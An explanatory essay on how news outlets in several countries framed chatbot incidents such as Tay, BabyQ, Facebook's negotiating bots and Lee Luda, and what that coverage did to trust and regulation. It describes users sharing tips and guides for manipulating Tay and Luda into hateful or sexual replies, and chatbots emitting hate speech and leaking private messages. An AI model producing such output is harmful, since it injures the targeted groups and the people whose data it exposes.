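# How news media in different countries reported chatbot incidents, and what the reporting did to public trust

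## What a chatbot incident, a news frame and public trust are

Chatbots are computer programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Since 2016, several have failed in public by insulting minorities, leaking private names and producing sexual images. Families have also sued over suicides in which they say a chatbot played a part. Journalists in different countries have sometimes reported these failures differently. Researchers in communication studies and psychology have asked how the coverage differs, and whether it affects how much people trust AI or how strictly they want governments to regulate it.

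Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is a well-known early example of why the way an incident is reported matters. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to post similar ones, and the company soon took it down. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) later used the episode to study news framing. To take two invented headlines, an editor in one country could have run "Trolls teach Microsoft chatbot to hate" and an editor in another "Microsoft releases racist chatbot", and both would have been accurate. Readers of the first would learn of an attack on a company's experiment and might want Twitter to ban the attackers, while readers of the second would learn of a defective product and might wonder who tested it.

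### Incidents, and the databases that list them

A chatbot incident is an event, reported in the news, in which a conversational AI system's output or data handling caused harm or offence, or allegedly did. A lawsuit therefore counts even before a court has ruled on it. The definition excludes failures that were never reported.

People who compile public lists of AI failures use similar definitions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the rule at the AI Incident Database, one of the largest lists. An entry must involve an alleged harm or near-harm and an AI system connected to it in some way, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. The definition used by another list, the AIAAIC repository, requires that the event "becomes public", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

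These lists are closer to a count of news than a count of failures. Members of the public send media reports to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review them. When Richards and her co-authors downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident, and a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates this work. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD starts with the press because many other incidents never become public, according to its *AI Incidents* overview.

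Incident counts can rise because chatbots fail more often, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for one type of incident, in which a chatbot talking with a US user about suicide or self-harm encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. In the OECD monitor they rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

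The researchers then estimated the number of bad conversations without relying on the press. Using OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, and assuming that other chatbots behaved similarly, they arrived at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on the subject grew from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the estimated share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33% while the database entries multiplied. The estimate is rough, and the researchers' own model put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%. Still, anyone who looked only at the entries would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous to talk to.

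The geographical skew is worse for comparisons between countries. In the AIAAIC repository, 46.9% of incidents were labelled "USA", against 6.5% for the UK and 5.9% for China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists among its limitations that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, though the US may well also have more AI that can fail. Changes in media and public attention also affect the counts over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public excitement about AI raises the number of recorded incidents, and that the number may fall as AI becomes routine and each failure attracts less coverage.

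Nobody can therefore use these databases to show that, say, Indian newspapers exaggerate chatbot failures and Japanese ones play them down. That would take a count of failures that didn't rely on press reports. The databases are good evidence of what journalists thought worth reporting and of how companies, victims and lawmakers reacted, and Richards and her co-authors recommend using them that way.

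### Frames

The standard definition of a frame comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). Writers frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts "more salient", meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be aggressors, and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

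Applied to chatbots, the four functions become four questions to ask of every case.

- Who was harmed? (the problem)
- Who acted? (the cause)
- Who is blamed? (the judgement)
- What should be done? (the remedy)

The second question is separate from the third, because a reporter can write that users typed the provocations and still hold the company responsible for releasing a program that would repeat them. Researchers call the answers to the second, third and fourth questions, taken together, the attribution of responsibility, meaning whether users, the company, the machine or the state caused the failure or must fix it.

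Many stories answer only some of the questions, and Entman thought that what journalists leave out can matter as much as what they put in. He observed that American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between war now and sanctions with war probably later. It rarely mentioned negotiation, so few readers were prompted to consider it. Similarly, a chatbot story that doesn't mention the people the chatbot insulted gives readers little reason to think about them.

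Entman cites an experiment on framing by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When other participants read that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22% did. It would be a mistake to expect swings that large from news about chatbots. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, relays a distinction between equivalence frames, which present identical information in different words, and emphasis frames, which stress different parts of a story. The disease experiment used equivalence frames. Newspapers mostly use emphasis frames, so their readers often get different facts as well as different wording, which makes it harder to tell what influenced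 them.

Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because people bring their own ideas to what they read. Other scholars find his definition too loose to be useful in practice. Graves-Sandriman reports this criticism and answers it with stricter criteria. She requires a frame to have identifiable wording, be common in journalism, differ clearly from other frames and be recognisable to people other than the researcher who proposed it.

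One way to meet those criteria is to fix the list of frames in advance and have several people check for them. Semetko and Valkenburg did this in *Framing European Politics* (2000) with Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around a 1997 European summit. Four coders answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each story, and they agreed at least 92% of the time on a test sample. The answers yielded five frames. The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the chatbot examples are illustrations.

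| Frame | What the coder looks for | Average score | In a chatbot story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of responsibility | A suggestion that government caused the problem or can relieve it | 0.50 | A minister promises new rules |
| Conflict | Disagreement or reproach between people, groups or countries | 0.39 | A government and a company quarrel over an answer |
| Economic consequences | Losses, gains or costs | 0.18 | The company's share price falls |
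| Human interest | A human face, private lives, emotive language | 0.17 | A mother reads out her son's last messages |
| Morality | A moral message, religion, advice on how to behave | 0.02 | A columnist condemns confiding in machines |

Researchers have since applied this scheme to many subjects, including Tay, but two details of the original study affect how it can be used. Semetko and Valkenburg scored responsibility so that a high figure meant the government was responsible. That suited European politics, but in chatbot stories the important question is often whether the users or the company are responsible, which the original score cannot show. The frame also varied greatly by subject, with news about Europe scoring 0.60 on responsibility and news about crime 0.13. A difference between Korean coverage of a privacy leak and American coverage of a suicide may therefore come from the subjects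 rather than the countries. A fair comparison needs coverage of the same incident, or at least the same kind of incident, in both countries.

### How coverage might reach the public

Framing concerns how people think about a subject. Agenda setting is the simpler idea that journalists make people regard a subject as important by giving it space and prominence, whatever opinion people then form of it. In a classic test during the 1968 US presidential campaign, researchers asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the voters' priorities followed those of the news media. Most later comparisons of the public's ranking of issues with the media's have found correlations of 0.5 or more, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On this theory, even a month of calm, fair stories about a chatbot could raise the number of people who name AI as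 a worry.

A broader theory, the social amplification of risk, covers what happens after publication. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some events that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while serious hazards such as smoking or indoor radon cause little. It compares society to a stereo receiver. Information about a risk passes through "stations" (scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners, friends), which strengthen some parts of the signal and weaken others. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and words with strong associations all strengthen the signal.

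People then respond, and the effects spread. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a cheese that the Swiss authorities recalled because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption, including of the French cheese, then fell by more than a quarter. They also argue that people judge an accident by what they think it means for the future. A train crash with many deaths may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains, whereas people take a small accident in an unfamiliar system as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. Chatbots have been unfamiliar for most of their history, so people would take even a trivial failure as a strong warning.

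Amplification in this theory does not mean exaggeration. The theory also covers attenuation, the weakening of a signal, as with smoking and radon, and Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. This leaves the theory open to the objection, raised in the James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic*, that it has never been clear whether the coverage or the risk itself is supposed to grow. The stations also do not always pass on the same signal. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) found that South Korean news stories and the comments beneath them diverged.

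### Trust in what, and in whom

Trust in AI is a willingness to rely on AI systems when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Some philosophers consider the phrase a mistake because a machine has no goodwill, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, so psychologists have something to measure. They distinguish between whether a system deserves trust, people's attitude towards it, and what people do. The attitude includes both whether people think the system works well and whether they think it is honest and decent. People's behaviour can differ from either judgement. In one study, people said they trusted AI advice on moral questions less than human advice, but they changed their judgements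 about as much in response to both.

Trust in AI companies is a separate belief that the people who run them are competent and will behave honestly, even when things go wrong. Trust in regulators is a belief that officials can and will make the companies behave. A single story can raise one kind of trust and lower another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Kasperson and colleagues write, public opposition to nuclear power grew, the owner suffered enormous losses and the industry faced stricter rules, although the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone.

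A reader who learns that a chatbot has leaked private conversations may stop confiding in chatbots, think worse of the company, and want more regulation, including action by the data protection authority. Her trust in that authority may rise if it acted quickly, or fall if she thinks it should have prevented the leak. A survey with the single question "Do you trust AI?" would capture only her lower trust in chatbots, and might miss even that if she still uses the same chatbot at work.

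### A test for sensational reporting

Critics often call coverage of AI sensational without saying what evidence would show that it isn't. Semetko and Valkenburg ranked whole outlets from sober to sensationalist, and found that the more sensationalist ones used more human interest framing and put less emphasis on government responsibility. Such a ranking helps describe a country's press, but it can't show whether a particular story is sensational, because a tabloid can print an accurate account and a serious newspaper can print an exaggerated one.

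A workable test for sensationalism compares a story with the documents behind it, such as a transcript, a court filing, a regulator's order or a company's statement. One person lists what the headline and opening paragraphs claim about danger, intention and novelty, then checks each claim against the documents the journalist could have seen at the time. If any claim goes beyond them, the report is sensational. A second person should repeat the exercise without knowing the first result.

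Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to play a murderer and it prints a threat. The headline "Chatbot threatens to kill user" fails the test, because the transcript shows a role-play and no intention. A distressing report about a suicide passes if the court papers support it, since alarm and emotion are not faults in themselves. But when the only document is the company's own statement, a reporter who rightly disbelieves it may look sensational. The test also detects only overstatement, so a bland story about a grave failure will pass.

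### What it would take to show that coverage changed trust

To conclude that reporting in one country made people there trust AI less than people elsewhere do, researchers need to show that the coverage differed, people saw it, opinion changed, and nothing else explains the change.

Content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of news items, can establish that the coverage differed. Most of the research uses this method. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 peer-reviewed articles and found that only ten compared countries or regions. He also noted a lack of studies connecting how journalists portray AI with what the public thinks of it, although several of the articles call for such studies.

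Researchers can use audience figures or survey questions to find out whether people saw the coverage. A Korean who has never heard of an American lawsuit cannot have lost trust because of it. To show that opinion changed, pollsters need to have asked comparable samples the same question before and after the incident. A single poll taken afterwards cannot show a change, even if it finds low trust.

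Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part. If trust falls in the month after a chatbot scandal, people may have reacted to the news, but they may also have used the chatbot themselves, lost work to it, or listened to a politician who was already campaigning against it. The agenda-setting correlations have the same problem, because journalists and voters may both be responding to the same events. Researchers avoid it with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare the answers, so that only the texts can account for a difference beyond chance. But the researchers choose what participants read, and participants usually answer within minutes. Researchers can learn only from the audience figures and the repeated polls whether anybody would have read the story at home and remembered it a month later.

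## 2016 to 2021: Tay, two Chinese chatbots, Facebook's bots and Lee Luda

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. The company meant it as entertainment and told users it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan swapped screenshots of their conversations, along with tips on a feature that made Tay repeat offensive statements. Tay soon praised Hitler and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer already the target of a well-known harassment campaign. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, reactivated it a week later and quickly withdrew it again.

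### Tay: an apology and a culprit

On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published a statement saying the company was "deeply sorry" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what happened. He also said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, so a journalist could have written an accurate story about either the apology or the attack.

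In the American magazine Fortune, Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) led with Microsoft's apology for Tay and described a research project that "went awry". The BBC also reported the apology in *Tay*, but said that the bot's views were the product of "nurture, not nature" and that people on the internet can be cruel. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* put Microsoft's admission in the headline, then called the failure "basically all our fault", apparently meaning the public's. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Madhumita Murgia of the British newspaper The Telegraph suggested that Microsoft would try to start a debate about how hateful Twitter users are.

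A study of Tay's coverage by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues shows how widely Microsoft's explanation spread. They collected 56 stories from 13 online outlets, including Spanish newspapers such as El País and ABC, the British edition of the Huffington Post, The Guardian, The New York Times and three technology titles. Three coders checked each story for the five standard news frames and recorded whom it presented as the culprit and the victim. Half of the stories used the responsibility frame and 14% used the conflict frame. None dealt mainly with money or morality.

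| Question | Answers, as a share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Twitter users 40%, Microsoft 17% |
| What caused the failure? | An organised attack about 33%, the interaction of people and software 18%, a fault in the learning code 14% |
| Who was harmed? | Tay 33%, the groups it insulted 12%, AI as a technology 9%, Twitter users or people in general 9%, Microsoft 5% |
| What was the result? | The shutdown and apology about 33%, Tay becoming a mirror of the worst of humanity 25% |

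A third of the stories described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" whom abusers had hurt. Only about seven named women, black people, Jewish people or other targets of its messages as the people harmed. The coders found no explicit discussion of the law or of what hate speech does to people. Most stories included nothing about what should happen next except that Microsoft had switched the program off and apologized.

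The researchers conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's version of events, and some of the evidence is strong. A third of the stories attributed the incident to an organised attack, as Lee's statement had. A fifth of the stories also repeated remarks that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made at a company conference around the same time about building technology that brings out the best of humanity. But people on message boards really had organised to corrupt Tay, so reporters who mentioned an attack were not simply repeating what Microsoft said. Lee's explanation let reporters blame people outside the company, and many did not ask why Microsoft had released a program that could be corrupted so easily.

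Others publicly criticized Tay's design soon after the shutdown. Neff and Nagy quote Quinn, who wrote that designers have failed if they don't consider how a product could hurt someone. They also quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who said it is a design flaw if people can teach a bot to be racist, and a large oversight on a platform with Twitter's history of harassment.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues overstate their case in places. In their discussion, they write that "most" of the news blamed an orchestrated attack, but their own figure is a third. They also judge the coverage by the standard that users are responsible for their own messages and Microsoft alone is responsible for Tay's. Someone who thinks the trolls deserve much of the blame will find the same percentages less damning.

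The sample is also narrow. The researchers chose Spanish outlets from a ranking of the most-read newspapers in Spain and added English-language titles that serve as references there. Adding or removing two or three stories would noticeably change the smaller percentages. The researchers do not break the results down by country, so readers cannot tell whether Spanish papers blamed users more than British or American ones did. They date the sample from April to November 2016. If that is right, it leaves out the first week of news, and every story in it appeared after Lee had offered his explanation. Reports from the first day, before anyone had heard of a coordinated attack, might have treated Microsoft more harshly.

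Neff and Nagy studied the public's response to Tay by reading 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April. They found two broad themes. In one, Tay was an innocent technology spoiled by humans, and its behaviour reflected how nasty people, or millennials in particular, are. In the other, Tay was a threat, and people joked or worried about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. The researchers did not count the tweets in each theme, and people who tweet under a chatbot's hashtag are not a representative sample of the public. Tweets in both themes tended to overlook the company that built and released Tay, blaming either bad people or out-of-control machines in general. The first theme closely matches what the newspapers printed, but they may not have been its source, since people who had watched the trolls at work could have reached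 the same view on their own.

### BabyQ and XiaoBing

Microsoft had based Tay on XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. Neff and Nagy wrote that American users had turned similar code into a "racist sociopath", while in China the bot was "by all accounts more functional and socialized". XiaoIce, called XiaoBing in Chinese, also got into trouble in the summer of 2017.

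Tencent, the company behind the messaging service QQ, had offered users XiaoBing and BabyQ, a bot from the Beijing company Turing Robot. At the start of August the Financial Times, Reuters and other foreign outlets reported that Tencent had withdrawn the two. Screenshots on Chinese social media showed replies that may have prompted the withdrawal. BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. When a user typed a slogan wishing the party long life, the bot asked whether something so corrupt and incompetent could live forever. XiaoBing had told users that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to go to America. Tencent said only that independent companies supplied the bots and that it was adjusting the service.

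Reuters tried BabyQ on its developer's website a few days later and found that it now changed the subject when asked about the party. The Reuters headline described the chatbots as "apparently re-educated". The joke fits the way foreign outlets told the story, with the bots as dissidents and the state as the villain. A third of the Tay stories had presented a machine corrupted by its users. XiaoBing came from the same technology as Tay and its users had goaded it too, but foreign outlets made its answers sound candid, even though neither program had opinions.

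The foreign stories mostly pass the test for sensational reporting. Tencent confirmed the withdrawal, and screenshots documented the answers. The reason given for the withdrawal was an inference, although a very good one, and Reuters marked it as an inference by writing "apparently".

Chinese editors had much less freedom to report the incident. The authorities license news outlets and direct what they publish on political subjects. A Chinese newspaper could report that Tencent was adjusting a third-party service, but to explain why, it would have had to print the chatbot's answers and so repeat the offence. This argument is based on the rules, not on a count of articles. If a count did find few Chinese stories about BabyQ, that would be evidence of censorship and would not show that Chinese journalists or readers lacked interest. Chinese reporters also could not hold the state responsible,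 as foreign reporters could. At most, they could blame the developers for a technical fault.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

People in Britain, India and the United States had read about another pair of chatbots that same week, but that story was largely wrong.

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching programs to negotiate. In the paper's game, two players chat to agree on how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of what the items are worth to them, so a hat may be worth a lot to one player and nothing to the other. If they agree, each scores the total value of the items they get. If they don't, both score zero. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a program to imitate them. They then had the program play against a copy of itself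 and adjusted it to earn more points.

When the researchers adjusted both copies at once, the wording drifted away from normal English, and the bots produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The bots were scored only on the deal, not on grammar. The researchers wanted a program that could bargain with people, so they kept one copy fixed on human-style language and adjusted only the other. The paper mentions this as an ordinary design choice.

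The American magazine Fast Company reported the drift in mid-July, asking in its headline whether humans should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. The article included the researchers' explanation. By the end of the month, other outlets were reporting the changed setting as an emergency. The Independent in Britain and Tech2 in India both said Facebook had shut the bots down after they began using a language of their own. BGR, an American site, said engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. A few days earlier, a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, over the dangers of AI had made news, which may have helped interest editors in a six-week-old paper.

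These reports fail all three parts of the test. They described a garbled conversation about balls as dangerous and claimed the bots intended it, when it resulted from a scoring rule that ignored grammar. They also presented the behavior as new, although researchers had seen it before when programs trained against each other. Reporters could have avoided these errors by reading the document, which had been freely available since June.

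On 31 July, Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time without anyone calling it shutting down AI. Gizmodo, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes debunked the story within about a day. But the myth persisted, and a few days later Reuters' story on BabyQ and XiaoBing listed Facebook's chatbots creating their own language among the precedents.

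The British, Indian and American versions barely differed, because outlets were rewriting one another and a single American article. The episode is therefore mostly a warning for anyone comparing countries, since coding a hundred of these stories would capture hardly more than one piece of independent reporting.

### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female student, handled slang well and remembered details from earlier in a conversation. It attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers, as Lee Hyo-jin reported for The Korea Times in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*.

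Luda was fluent because Scatter Lab trained it on real conversations from KakaoTalk, the messaging app that more than 90% of South Koreans use. The company got them from its apps Text At and Science of Love, where people uploaded their KakaoTalk conversations with a partner to get an estimate of how affectionate the partner was. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Luda's replies were therefore often messages that a real woman had written to somebody else, so they could contain real prejudice, names and addresses.

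The trouble began on 30 December, when a user of Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, posted about treating Luda as a sexual object. Others shared guides to getting sexual replies from it. Luda also told users that it hated lesbians and that priority seats for pregnant women were disgusting. On 8 January Scatter Lab replied that it had expected harassment and taken precautions, but had not blocked every improper conversation. Former users of Science of Love then realised where Luda's sentences came from. The company announced on 11 January that it was suspending the service, and on 15 January it promised to destroy the database and the model.

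#### The first stories

Some Korean headlines at the time treated Luda as a victim, much as Tay had been called a "baby robot". One reported that sexual harassment of the "20-year-old AI woman" had begun within a week of launch. But the Korean discussion also covered real women. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, asked why the developers had chosen this age and sex when women of 20 are so often harassed in South Korea. A later paper by Oh, *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, made the same objection at length and argued that the persona repeated the industry's habit of making obliging machines female. Treating Tay as a person drew sympathy towards it and away from the people it had insulted, whereas Luda's human persona led some critics to question the company's choice of her age and sex.

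Two English-language newspapers in Seoul quoted the same expert on the Luda affair, but The Korea Herald spread the blame across society while The Korea Times placed it on the chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab. In the Herald article, *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*, Shim (2021) reported that Jeon Chang-bae, head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, blamed a lack of awareness of ethics and wanted both developers and users to follow the guidelines. A primary school teacher added that parents and schools might have failed, and the article left the official inquiry into Scatter Lab's data to its final paragraph. In The Korea Times, Jeon held the company "fundamentally responsible" for launching a service it had not tested enough.

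Both articles recalled Tay, though in the Herald's case the comparison may have been misleading. Shim attributed Luda's remarks to the system being fed users' interactions, including homophobic ones, which is roughly what happened to Tay. According to the privacy regulator's findings three months later, users played a smaller part. They could provoke Luda, but its replies came from a stock of messages that Scatter Lab had collected itself.

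#### From hate speech to private messages

Few foreigners read Korean-language news, so the best evidence on it is a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that occur together. Choi and Hong (2021), in *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications*, searched the portal Naver for articles about Luda published between June 2020 and 9 February 2021. They kept the 963 that Naver carried in its own format, then dropped duplicates, very short items and news round-ups, which left 849. They modelled three periods separately, assigned each article to its most likely topic, and named the topics after reading typical headlines.

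| Period | Articles | Topics and their share of the period's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 January | 6 | Too few to model |
| 8 to 12 January | 340 | The shutdown 25.3%, discrimination and hate speech 23.8%, KakaoTalk messages collected without consent 21.2%, sexual harassment 17.9%, leaked personal data 11.8% |
| 13 to 15 January | 256 | Deletion of the model and data 54.7%, the need for AI ethics 30.1%, rules against hate speech at Kakao 10.2%, a quarrel over sexual fan fiction 5.1% |
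| 16 January to 9 February | 247 | The victims' lawsuit 26.7%, data rules for AI developers 17.0%, risks to businesses 16.6%, complaints by civic groups 15.4%, rules against AI discrimination 9.7%, ethics teaching and policy 8.9%, fan fiction and gender conflict 5.7% |

For most of the short time Luda was available, the press gave the public little warning about it. Only six articles appeared before 8 January, and their most common words were harmless, such as "friend", "everyday" and "messenger". By then, hundreds of thousands of people were using Luda, and the posts about abusing it were more than a week old. The press then published 340 articles in five days.

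The focus of the coverage then moved from what Luda said to how Scatter Lab had obtained the messages. In the first five days, harassment and hate speech together accounted for 42% of the articles, and consent and leaks for 33%. In the three days after the shutdown, more than half of the articles were about the deletion of the model and data. In the last period, 59% were about the lawsuit, the data rules and the civic groups' complaints. Hate speech still prompted the articles on ethics and on rules against discrimination.

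Part of the jump to 54.7% is due to timing, since Scatter Lab announced the deletion on 15 January and any newspaper would cover such an announcement. But the model's keywords for the topic include "consent" and "investigation". In one of the typical headlines Choi and Hong list, the news outlet asks what will become of the ten billion KakaoTalk messages behind Science of Love, and reports that the company won't destroy them all. These reporters were questioning the company as well as repeating its announcement, and Microsoft faced rather little of that kind of questioning in the stories about Tay.

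A topic model cannot show who got the blame. It would put an article supporting the plaintiffs in the lawsuit under the same topic as one expressing concern about start-ups. Each period also has its own model, so topics don't match exactly from one period to the next, and the percentages I have added up show the direction of change but not its exact size.

#### The regulator and the courts

Civic groups wanted more than an apology, and on 13 January they urged the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, to investigate Scatter Lab thoroughly and punish it. They said that clear legal norms should replace reliance on companies' goodwill, Asia Economy reported. By 22 January they were also blaming the government for promoting the "big data industry" and pushing to revise the law, according to *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).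 The Tay study does not include the state among the culprits. Meanwhile, 286 people had applied to join a collective lawsuit, as Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, and later headlines gave the number as about 400.

The regulator had opened its investigation on 12 January. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, credits media reports with prompting it. Of the incidents between 2016 and 2021, this is the clearest case of coverage leading to official action, although it is evidence about a regulator's behaviour and not about public trust. The commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021, and found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Its main findings concerned four practices:

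- Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.
- The only basis for this was a clause on "New Service Development" in the login terms of the two older apps. The commission ruled that users could not have guessed from it that their messages would end up in a chatbot, so it did not count as explicit consent.
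- From October 2019 to January 2021 the company had left 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.
- The company's services did not check ages, and it faced the charge of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

The penalty was 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, so Oh's figure of 133 million looks like a mistake. Yonhap called the penalty hefty. It amounted to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used, and less than 2% of the 6.4 billion won the company had raised from investors.

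Headlines about the decision used stronger words than the findings support. Yonhap, the national news agency, wrote that the start-up had leaked "a massive amount of personal information". The documented leak was the 1,431 messages on GitHub, plus whatever Luda revealed in conversation. Scatter Lab had misused the billions of other messages, which is arguably worse but is not a leak. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* was closer to the findings with its metaphor of theft. In Britain, the technology site Verdict wrote of a "flagrant disregard for people's privacy". All three headlines were about data, and the violations did not include the hate speech that had made Luda famous abroad in January.

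The lawsuit took over four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company had argued that it had disguised people's identities well enough, and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which Korean law partly exempts from consent. The court rejected both arguments. Wooyoung Lee's (2025) *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person and that Scatter Lab appealed. Even the lowest award is hundreds of times the regulator's penalty per user.

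Lawmakers have since given AI developers another way to use personal data. From March 2027, an amendment published in September 2026 will let companies build AI with data they lawfully collected for a different purpose. The regulator must approve each case, and the company must show that anonymous or disguised data would not work, according to a ZDNet Korea column by the lawyer Hwang Hye-jin (2026). Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022, and in November 2026 it announced a safety team under its chief executive for its current service, Zeta, according to the Korean business daily Edaily (2026).

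### Why Tay ended in an apology and Luda in court

The four framing questions get different answers in the two cases.

| Question | Tay | Lee Luda |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | Most often Tay itself, seldom the groups it insulted | Minorities and women, then the people who had written the messages |
| Who acted? | Twitter users | Users who harassed Luda, then the company that had taken the messages |
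| Who is blamed? | Users, more than twice as often as Microsoft | Users, schools and the company at first, then the company and, for civic groups, the government |
| What should be done? | Switch it off and apologise | Delete the model and data, investigate, compensate, write data rules |

The answers for Luda are less certain than those for Tay, because they come from topics, headlines and a few articles rather than from coded stories. The incidents were also too different to show whether Korean journalists are tougher on technology companies than Western ones. Tay ran for 16 hours and Luda for almost three weeks. Most importantly, Microsoft said that it had built Tay from public data, while Scatter Lab had used people's private conversations with their partners.

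Because of that difference, the Korean case had plaintiffs. A woman disgusted by Tay's tweets would have struggled to find a law that Microsoft had broken, and the United States had no general privacy statute in 2016. Someone who had uploaded messages to Science of Love had a specific grievance, a law that covered it and a regulator that could impose fines. Reporters could therefore follow the Korean case for months, through events such as an investigation, a filing and a ruling, whereas there was little new to report about Tay once Microsoft had withdrawn it.

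If Luda had only insulted people, its story would probably have ended much like Tay's. South Korea had no general law against discrimination, and one of the articles in Choi and Hong's sample quotes a legal scholar calling for one. The people Luda described as creepy or disgusting got an apology and a debate about ethics, but nobody was fined for those remarks.

Scatter Lab's first response had resembled Microsoft's. The company said that it had expected abuse and taken precautions, and Choi and Hong cite a headline in which the developer appeals for self-restraint. This response might have worked while the story was about what users had got Luda to say, but it didn't answer the complaint about consent, because Scatter Lab itself had written "New Service Development" into the login terms.

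## 2022 and 2023: Bing, a death in Belgium and the Italian ban on ChatGPT

In June 2022, news media around the world reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. The public could not use LaMDA. Google had asked Lemoine to find out whether it was prejudiced, and he came to his belief after questioning it about religion and other subjects. The Washington Post broke the story on 11 June in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022).

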